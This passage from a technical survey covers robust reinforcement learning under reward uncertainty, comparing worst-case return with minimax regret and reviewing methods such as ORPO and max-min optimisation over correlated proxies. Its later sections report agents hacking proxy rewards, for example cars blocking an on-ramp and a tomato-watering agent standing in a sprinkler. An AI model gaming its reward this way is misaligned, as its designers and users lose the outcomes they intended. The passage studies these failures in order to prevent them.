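The first experiment compared one ball around the whole reward table with a separate ball for each state. Gadot and colleagues generated random problems with 5, 10 and 15 states, five actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, and trained a policy for each kind of ball at a range of radii. They drew 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution centred on the nominal rewards, with correlated errors, and averaged each policy's return over the worst 5% of the draws. The policies trained with a single ball had higher averages and were less sensitive to the choice of radius.

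Both methods used the same radius $\alpha$, but one applied it to the whole table and the other to each state separately. With 15 states, the separate balls allow a total error of $\sqrt{15}\,\alpha$, almost four times what the single ball allows. A comparison at equal $\alpha$ therefore mixes the effect of coupling with the effect of a larger set. Testing many radii reduces this problem. The paper lists only one random seed, so the results may also depend on the particular problems generated from that seed.

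The second experiment used two simulated control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and in Ant, a four-legged robot has to move forward. The researchers added a penalty that applied only within a range of accelerations for the car and a range of sideways positions for the robot. They trained with a range of 1 and tested with ranges from 0 to 2 for the car and 0 to 4 for the robot, using 10 random seeds for each method.

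The comparison methods were PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and domain randomisation, which varies the reward during training. When the test range was far from the training range, frequency regularisation achieved higher returns than both, although domain randomisation, unlike frequency regularisation, used other ranges during training.

It also beat ordinary PPO under the unchanged reward. A policy that gives up nominal return for protection would normally do worse there, and the researchers point to earlier findings that regularisation can improve average performance. Regularisation may also explain some of the advantage under changed rewards. The tests varied one penalty range instead of searching for the worst reward in the ball, so they measure how well the policies cope with one kind of change but do not check the worst-case guarantee. If the code used the update as printed,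 the penalty in these two tasks also differed from the one in the theory.

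## Worst-case return or worst-case regret

The linear programs for coupled rewards find the policy with the highest robust return, but a designer may not want that policy. It can give up a large reward under one plausible reward function for a small gain under another. The main alternative compares each policy with the best policy for the same reward function. The gap between them is the policy's regret:

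$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r) - J(\pi, r).$$

A minimax regret policy minimises $\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r)$. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) traces the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

### A constant that changes the worst case

Take one state with two actions and $\gamma = 0$. The rewards of actions 1 and 2 are either $(10, 6)$ or $(0, 1)$.

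| Policy | Return under (10, 6) | Return under (0, 1) | Regret under (10, 6) | Regret under (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.8 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the agent plays action 1 with probability $x$, its lowest return is $1-x$, so the worst-case criterion always picks action 2. The agent's two possible regrets are $4(1-x)$ and $x$. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $x = 0.8$.

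Adding 10 to both entries of $(0, 1)$ gives $(10, 11)$. The lowest return becomes $6 + 4x$, so the policy that maximizes worst-case return now always plays action 1. The regret under $(10, 11)$ is $11 - (11 - x) = x$, as before, so the minimax regret policy still plays action 1 with probability 0.8.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in one candidate adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return under that candidate. The order of the policies and the gaps between their returns stay the same, but the returns shift relative to those under the other candidates, so a different candidate may become the worst case. This matters when the designer learns rewards from people's comparisons, which reveal differences between rewards but not their absolute level.

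Minimax regret is equivalent to maximising the robust return after shifting each candidate reward function so that its best attainable return is zero. The two criteria therefore agree whenever all candidates have the same best return, as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ do in the earlier one-state example. Subtracting the return of a fixed reference policy also removes the arbitrary constant.

Regret is still sensitive to scale. Doubling the candidate reward $(10, 6)$ to $(20, 12)$ does not change how it ranks policies, but it raises the minimax-regret policy's probability of choosing action 1 from 0.8 to 0.89.

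### A floor or a bounded loss

If returns below some level are unacceptable, for example because they would bankrupt a company, a designer needs the minimum that the robust return guarantees. If that level is 0.5, the minimax regret policy in the table is unsuitable because its return under $(0,1)$ is only 0.2.

Worst-case return can also be easier to compute than worst-case regret. In *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) choose medical treatments by their worst-case expected outcome when a temporary, unrecorded factor may affect both the treatment and the patient's next state. The uncertainty in their model is rectangular, so they can find the best treatment rule by working backwards one stage at a time.

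Minimax regret instead limits how far a policy's return can fall below that of the best policy for the true reward function. For the minimax regret policy, this shortfall is at most 0.8 under any candidate in the table. Regan and Boutilier argue that regret is a more intuitive measure because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under it. The worst-case criterion selects the policy that is best under $(0,1)$, where the choice of policy changes the return by at most 1, even though that policy falls 4 short of the best under $(10,6)$.

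A drawback of regret is that it depends on which other actions are available. Suppose actions 1 and 2 have rewards $(10,6)$ under the first candidate and $(0,1)$ under the second, and we add action 3, with reward $-20$ under the first and 5 under the second. The best return under the second candidate rises from 1 to 5. The minimax regret policy now always plays action 2, with a maximum regret of 4, so adding action 3 changes the policy even though the policy never uses it. Adding an action cannot change how the robust return ranks the existing policies, because each policy's robust return depends only on its own rewards.

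### Computing minimax regret

For a finite list of candidates and known transitions, the computation is easy. The designer solves an ordinary MDP for each $r_k$ to get its best return $J^*(r_k)$, and then solves the linear program

$$\min_{\mu \in \mathcal{Q},\, t} \ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^*(r_k) - \langle \mu, r_k \rangle \le t \quad \text{for every } k.$$

$J^*$ is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so the regret is convex and reaches its maximum over a polytope of rewards at a corner. But a polytope can have too many corners to list, since intervals for just 50 rewards give $2^{50}$ of them.

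Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax regret policy for uncertain rewards is NP-hard. The adversary chooses both a reward function and the policy to compare against, so its objective multiplies two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier therefore build up a short list of reward functions. A linear program finds the best policy against the current list, and a mixed-integer program then finds the reward function that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The process stops when no reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ gives the current policy more regret than those already listed. The mixed-integer step limited the exact method to small problems. A linear approximation of that step was much faster, and its average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%.

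Worst-case regret only requires comparing a policy with policies that are optimal for some plausible reward function. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) finds these policies by dividing the reward set into regions, each with its own optimal policy, and moving from each region to its neighbours. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the number of these policies, which can be very large.

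### Why a one-step recursion fails

For a single known reward function, regret does have a Bellman equation. Let $v^*_r$ be the optimal value function for $r$. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards loses

$$g_r(s,a) = v^*_r(s) - r(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*_r(s').$$

The regret from $s$ is the expected loss at this step plus the discounted expected regret from the next state. Over a whole run, the intermediate values $v^*_r$ cancel, so the regret equals $v^*_r(s) - v^\pi_r(s)$. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) prove the corresponding equation for costs in tasks that end at a goal in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*.

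A robust version would take the worst $r$ separately at each step. With coupled rewards, this causes the same pessimism as the rectangular hull. Regret is harder still because $g_r(s,a)$ contains $v^*_r$ and so depends on rewards in later states. Choosing a new reward function at each step also changes the optimum against which the agent's loss is measured.

The recursion can overstate worst-case regret even if the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs, although Rigter and colleagues state that it is exact in that case. Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 1 or continue to a second state, where one action gives 0 and the other gives either 0 or 1. Only that last reward is uncertain, and there is no discounting. A policy that continues and takes the action that always gives 0 has a regret of 1 whether the uncertain reward is 0 or 1, because the best possible return is always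 1. The recursion gives 2 because it sets the uncertain reward to 0 when it evaluates the decision to continue and to 1 when it evaluates the action in the second state, counting a loss of 1 each time.

The proof shows that independent choices always combine into a plausible model, but not that losses measured against different optima add up to the regret in that model. In general the recursion gives only an upper bound on the worst-case regret, since the adversary could use the same model at every step.

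They also write that deterministic policies suffice in the independent case. But if the rewards of two actions can each be 0 or 1 independently, always taking the same action has a maximum regret of 1, while choosing between them with a fair coin has a maximum regret of $1/2$.

For coupled uncertainty, Rigter and colleagues make the adversary keep the same model for $n$ steps at a time. Doubling $n$ never makes the best upper bound worse, and for large $n$ the problem approaches the original one. In simulated disaster rescue and in underwater glider navigation, larger $n$ reduced the maximum regret but took much more computation.

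Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, show that rectangularity does not make regret easy to compute. Even when the rewards are known and each transition probability has its own interval, deciding whether a given policy's regret exceeds a limit is NP-hard. They instead use robust Bellman operators to compute upper bounds. The simplest bound is the optimal value under the most favourable model minus the policy's robust value. For the A-B loop with interval rewards, this bound is $2 - 2/3 = 4/3$ from A, although the true regret is 0 because the agent has only one action. Their tighter bound cancels the reward whenever the policy and the optimum take the same action, so it equals 0 here.

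They applied this approach to the treatment of high blood pressure, where doctors may want several acceptable options. They could offer alternatives to 93.6% of the about 32 million adults who had more than one admissible treatment. The loss was guaranteed to be at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years under every forecast they considered, whichever recommended treatments doctors and patients chose over time.

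### Asking about the rewards that matter

If the maximum regret is too high, the designer can ask people for more information about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of the form "Is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?", with $b$ at the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves it. They ask about the state-action pair with the largest product of interval width and occupancy, using the pair's occupancy under the minimax regret policy or the adversary's comparison policy, whichever is larger. A pair with a wide interval gets a low priority if neither policy visits it.

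The earlier pair of actions, with rewards in $[0.4, 0.5]$ and $[0.3, 10]$, shows how the choice of criterion affects which questions are asked. The worst-case policy always takes the first action. If the designer weights the intervals by that policy's occupancy, every question is about the narrow interval, and the agent never learns whether the other action's reward is as high as 10. The minimax regret policy takes the action with the wide interval about 98% of the time, so the first question is whether that action's reward is at least 5.15, and if it is, that action is certainly the better one.

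Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random MDPs with 10 states, five actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. The maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of the remaining uncertainty did not matter for choosing a policy. Always halving the widest interval reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered the regret more slowly.

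Except in the early rounds, their method also achieved higher worst-case returns than the procedures that maximised worst-case return directly, because its questions were more informative. A second test, on allocating computing resources between two servers, had 900 unknown rewards. The method's regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and it asked about only 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for the version based on worst-case return.

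In these tests the answers always matched the true rewards, whereas a wrong answer could exclude the true reward function from the set.

### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the designer can prepare only a few policies in advance, but will learn the true model shortly before the agent starts. A rescue team, for instance, may be able to train for only a few plans before it knows which roads are blocked. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) choose $k$ policies to minimise the largest regret across the possible models, given that the agent will use whichever of the $k$ is best for the true model.

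In the two-action example, preparing both actions reduces the maximum regret to zero but leaves the worst-case return at 1, because no policy can get more than 1 under $(0,1)$. A second policy therefore brings no benefit under the worst-case criterion, even though it raises the return under $(10,6)$ from 6 to 10.

Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state, and prove that the problem is NP-hard even for $k = 1$. Their proof uses models with different transitions, so it does not contradict the linear program for a finite list of rewards. Their algorithm searches over ways to group the models and over one policy for each group, and discards options that cannot improve on the best solution so far. On all six kinds of test problem, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, and on two of them it eliminated regret.

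### Are worst-case policies needlessly cautious?

Rigter and colleagues describe worst-case policies as overly conservative and say they perform poorly in most plausible models. Some of this conservatism comes from treating coupled rewards as rectangular, which the designer can avoid. In the two-action example, the uncertainty set couples rewards only within a single state, so the recursion is exact and the choice of action 2 follows from the worst-case criterion itself.

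Caution can also be unnecessary when several policies have the same robust return. If one action gives a reward between 0 and 1 and another gives a reward between 0 and 10, both have a worst case of 0, and a robust method may choose either. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to break such ties. It calls a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every plausible model and better under at least one. For s-rectangular uncertain transitions, the paper proves that at least one policy with the highest robust return is best-effort.

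The algorithm for finding a best-effort policy first runs robust value iteration and keeps only the robustly optimal policies. A second pass then picks the policy with the best result under the most favourable transitions. If several policies remain, the algorithm compares how quickly their values improve as the transitions move away from the worst case. On a gridworld with 10,000 states, the second pass increased the running time from about 50 to 55 seconds. A standard tool without this pass chose the best-effort action in 21% to 85% of the states, depending on the order in which the actions were listed. With the second pass, the best-effort action was chosen in every state, regardless of the order.

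For a finite list of rewards, a second linear program finds a best-effort policy, even on a coupled set. It maximises the average return over the candidate rewards, subject to the return under each being at least the best robust return $t^*$. The solution is best-effort because any policy that was at least as good under every candidate and better under one would also meet these constraints and have a higher average.

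Breaking ties doesn't help in the two-action example, because action 2 is the only choice that guarantees a return of 1. But the designer can accept a lower floor in the second program. Lowering it from 1 to 0.2 gives the minimax regret policy and raises the average return over the two candidates from 3.5 to 4.7.

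## Guarding against reward hacking by optimising for the worst plausible reward

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the reward function its designer wrote but badly on what the designer actually wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars earned a reward for the average speed of all traffic. The cars learned to block the on-ramp, so vehicles on the motorway moved freely while those on the ramp stopped. Average speed was a proxy for the short commute times the designers wanted.

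Maximising the worst-case return over a set of plausible true rewards is a natural defence against reward hacking, but the designer has to choose the set. A norm ball around the proxy reward is often unsuitable. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases, the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that the designer chose a proxy reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment the designer had in mind, and ask which true rewards would make that choice likely. If the training environment has no lava, a reward function that penalises lava produces the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, so the agent should treat both as plausible.

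Their agent samples reward functions from the resulting probability distribution and plans for the worst of them. In gridworlds where lava appeared only after training, it entered lava less often than an agent that took the proxy reward literally. A drawback is that the agent would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The researchers compared two ways of taking the minimum. The agent can use the single worst reward function for a whole trajectory, or the worst one at each step, as a robust Bellman operator does. The step-by-step minimum is more pessimistic, but it worked substantially better in their tests. They suggest this was because the agent had only a limited sample of reward functions. The whole-trajectory minimum needs one sampled function that gives low reward to every dangerous terrain at once, while the step-by-step minimum can combine several. These combinations, which form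 the rectangular hull of the sample, made up for plausible reward functions that were missing from it.

They also had to fix each reward function's arbitrary constant, and got the best results by setting the reward of the average behaviour in training to zero.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy using a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Let $d^\pi = (1-\gamma)\mu^\pi$ be the share of discounted time that a policy $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair. These shares sum to one. In the rest of this section, a policy's return is its average reward weighted by these shares, which equals $1-\gamma$ times the usual return.

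A proxy is a correlated proxy if its rewards have a positive correlation coefficient $\kappa$ with the true rewards over state-action pairs drawn from the reference policy's distribution $d^{\text{ref}}$. (The papers call this coefficient $r, which here is the reward.) Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The definition does not limit the proxy's errors in states the reference policy never visits, like the blocked on-ramp.

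Let $z$ be the proxy after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both under $d^{\text{ref}}$, and let $\bar z^\pi$ be the average of $z$ under $d^\pi$. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference:

$$\chi^2_\pi = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the improvement in true return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

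$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\bar z^\pi - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\chi_\pi\right).$$

Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the expression in brackets. The penalty for leaving the reference policy's usual states and actions increases as the correlation decreases.

RLHF normally penalises the KL divergence between action probabilities instead. This can fail in a long task, because small changes in the actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to give a general lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

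The researchers tested ORPO on five tasks. Besides traffic and insulin, these were choosing lockdown levels in a pandemic, watering tomatoes in a gridworld and training a language model. The pandemic proxy left out political costs, and the insulin proxy prioritised the cost of treatment over health. The tomato proxy paid a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one supplied the "true" reward. The table gives median true returns over five random seeds:

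| Task | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In every task, optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking, and ORPO beat the reference policy. The researchers chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true return, which a designer normally cannot see.

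### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO optimises a lower bound that is usually not exact. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng compute the worst case itself. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that, under the reference policy, has correlation $\kappa$ with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation. We can set the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, because other values shift and scale every policy's worst-case return in the same way. The reference policy then has a return of 0 under every reward function in the set, which removes the arbitrary constant that can distort worst-case comparisons.

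The constraints are averages under the reference policy, but the return is an average under the policy we are evaluating. A change of measure expresses both in the same terms. Let $L(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$. Then

$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L\, r],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average under $d^{\text{ref}}$.

Liu and colleagues find the minimum using Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way. Every reward function in the set has the form

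$$r = \kappa z + \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\; e,$$

where $e$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $z$. The adversary can choose only $e$. Since $e$ has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with $z$, we can subtract $1 + \bar z^\pi z$ from $L$ without changing $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L\,e]$. The root mean square of what remains is $\sqrt{\chi^2_\pi - (\bar z^\pi)^2}$. The adversary does the most damage by making $e$ point in exactly the opposite direction, so the worst-case return is

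$$\kappa\, \bar z^\pi - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2_\pi - (\bar z^\pi)^2}.$$

If the true reward is in the set, this is a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference policy.

For example, take one state with four actions. The reference policy picks each action equally often, the proxy rewards are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and the correlation is 0.6.

| Policy | Proxy return | ORPO's lower bound | Exact worst case |
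|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions 1 and 2 equally often | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Action 1 three times as often as action 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | −0.64 | −0.53 |

The last three policies have the same proxy return, but only the even split has the same true return under every reward function in the set. The constraints require the true rewards of actions 1 and 2 to add up to 1.2, so splitting evenly between them always gives 0.6. If the agent always takes action 1, the adversary can reduce its true return to -0.53 by choosing the rewards $(-0.53, 1.73, -0.6, -0.6)$, which still have a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy.

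The exact formula and ORPO's bound are both positive exactly when $\bar z^\pi > \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\chi_\pi$, so they identify the same policies as better than the reference. Among policies with the same proxy return, both methods also prefer the one with the lowest $\chi_\pi$. Because $\chi_\pi$ is a convex function of the occupancy measure, a policy with the best worst-case return also maximises ORPO's objective for some penalty weight. In theory, then, the new method's advantage is that it calculates how strong the penalty should be for a given correlation, whereas ORPO's designer must find the right weight by trial and error.

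### Why the method does not use a robust Bellman recursion

With several states, the uncertainty set is coupled, because the mean, variance and correlation are averages over all of them. Suppose the four actions become four states that the reference policy visits equally often. A policy that divides its time evenly between the first two states has a worst-case return of 0.6. But each state's reward can individually be as low as −0.53, so a robust Bellman operator would use −0.53 in both and give an average of −0.53. No reward function in the set assigns −0.53 to both states, because a reward of −0.53 in one forces 1.73 in the other.

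Liu and colleagues therefore optimise the return through the occupancy measure, which makes a small problem with known transitions a convex program. For large problems they repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Train a discriminator on these pairs and the reference policy's to estimate $L$.
3. Use $L$ and the average proxy reward to calculate the worst-case objective.
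4. Update the policy with PPO.

The estimate of $L$ was a weak point in ORPO. In the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, which is what random guessing gives ($2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$). Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for many more steps, which raised the total training time from about 5 hours to 10 for traffic and from 7 hours to 37 for insulin.

### What happened in the experiments

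They compared their max-min method with ORPO on the same five tasks, and added a version of ORPO with the longer discriminator training. For each task they tried correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 and aimed to keep the one with the best worst-case return. The following worst-case returns are in standard deviations of the reward and leave out state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits:

| Task | ORPO | ORPO, longer training | Max-min |
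|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

The max-min policies did best in four tasks, often by a huge margin. However, every number in the table is negative, and the reference policy's worst-case return is 0. An exact optimiser would never return a policy with a negative worst case, because it could choose the reference policy instead. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, training started from the reference policy, so the algorithm made the worst case worse. None of the max-min policies is guaranteed to avoid reward hacking.

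The true returns were much closer together:

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

Max-min beat the reference policy in all five tasks, but ORPO had a higher true return than max-min in three. ORPO's penalty weight was chosen using the true return, which gave it an advantage. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, longer discriminator training accounts for almost all of the difference between ORPO and max-min.

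The researchers also measured average returns. For each of several correlation levels, they drew 1,000 reward functions by varying the weights on the features of the traffic and pandemic rewards. Max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. It also had the highest average in a similar test on the tomato task, which used only 20 reward functions.

### What the guarantee depends on

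If a policy has a positive proxy return, its worst case improves as the correlation $\kappa$ rises, so the designer needs only a lower bound on the true correlation. Overestimating it is dangerous. If $\kappa$ is really 0.4 in the four-action example, the even split earns 0.4 instead of the predicted 0.6, and always taking action 1 can earn as little as −0.90.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating $\kappa$ from a sample of state-action pairs with known true rewards. With 100 independent pairs and a sample correlation of 0.6, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.71. Liu and colleagues also propose minimising the largest regret over the possible values of $\kappa$, but leave this for future work.

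The choice of $\kappa$ mattered a great deal. The researchers tried nine values in each task, and only two gave a max-min policy with a higher true return than the reference for traffic, three for the pandemic, three for insulin and five for tomatoes. The other 23 of the 36 policies counted as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. The values that the researchers selected all gave policies that beat the reference, although for tomatoes $\kappa = 0.2$ gave a better worst-case return than their choice of 0.4.

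The true reward has to be in the set. One variant of the method, for example, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, and takes the worst case over the weights. This rules out many implausible reward functions, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy may be exploiting.

The linear variant had worst-case returns of 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic when the worst case was taken over weights on the proxy's own features. Both were above the reference policy's 0. They fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the researchers used the true reward's features instead, which in the pandemic task only added political cost, a feature the proxy had left out. The linear policies still had good true returns of −675 for traffic and −9.90 for the pandemic, where they did better than any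 other method.

The variant's closed-form solution solves a slightly different problem from the one the paper states. The stated problem requires nonnegative weights, but the solution imposes this constraint after a change of coordinates that mixes the features. Unless the features are uncorrelated in the relevant sense, nonnegative weights in the new coordinates can correspond to negative weights in the original ones.

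**The reference policy has to visit enough of the state space.** The correlation does not constrain the reward of a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. The adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low, so any policy that ever visits the pair has no finite worst case. The worst-case returns above therefore leave such pairs out.

How much unvisited pairs matter depends on the lowest physically possible reward. In the tomato task, the max-min policy spent about 0.001% of its time on them, compared with 0.003% for ORPO with longer training. Including these pairs would put max-min ahead only if the lowest possible reward were below roughly −13,000 standard deviations. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator found no unvisited pairs for any policy, but the researchers warn that it may have missed them.

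A language model gives almost every response a positive probability, which formally satisfies the coverage condition, but responses it gives very rarely are, for practical purposes, as unconstrained as ones it never gives. If a policy always gives responses that the reference model would produce with probability one in a million, $\chi_\pi$ is about 1,000, and at a correlation of 0.4 the worst-case return is roughly 900 standard deviations below the reference.

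### Taking the worst of several reward models

Developers who score each response by the lowest of several reward models do not have to choose a correlation. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), this should prevent over-optimisation if, for every response the policy gives, at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. It can be a different model each time.

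Hahami and colleagues also describe a less conservative rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance of the models' scores from their average. Like taking the minimum, this rule can fail when all the models overrate the same response.

The arbitrary constant is a problem here too, because if one model's scores for a prompt are all far below the others', that model always supplies the minimum and the other models have no effect. To prevent this, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* recentres each model's scores using held-out responses to the same prompt before taking the minimum.

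*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a single reward model against the policy. The policy draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward model learns to lower the policy's average score relative to a reference policy while still fitting the human comparisons. Comparing the two policies cancels the constants. Using one reward model for all responses also avoids the extra pessimism of taking the minimum separately for each response.

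The language-model experiment by Liu and colleagues included an ensemble of five reward models that started from the same 70-million-parameter model and differed only in their random seeds. Training on their average score raised the true reward from 15.97 to only 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO, even though the ensemble policy had the highest proxy score of the three. This result does not show how well training on the ensemble's lowest score, rather than its average, would have worked.
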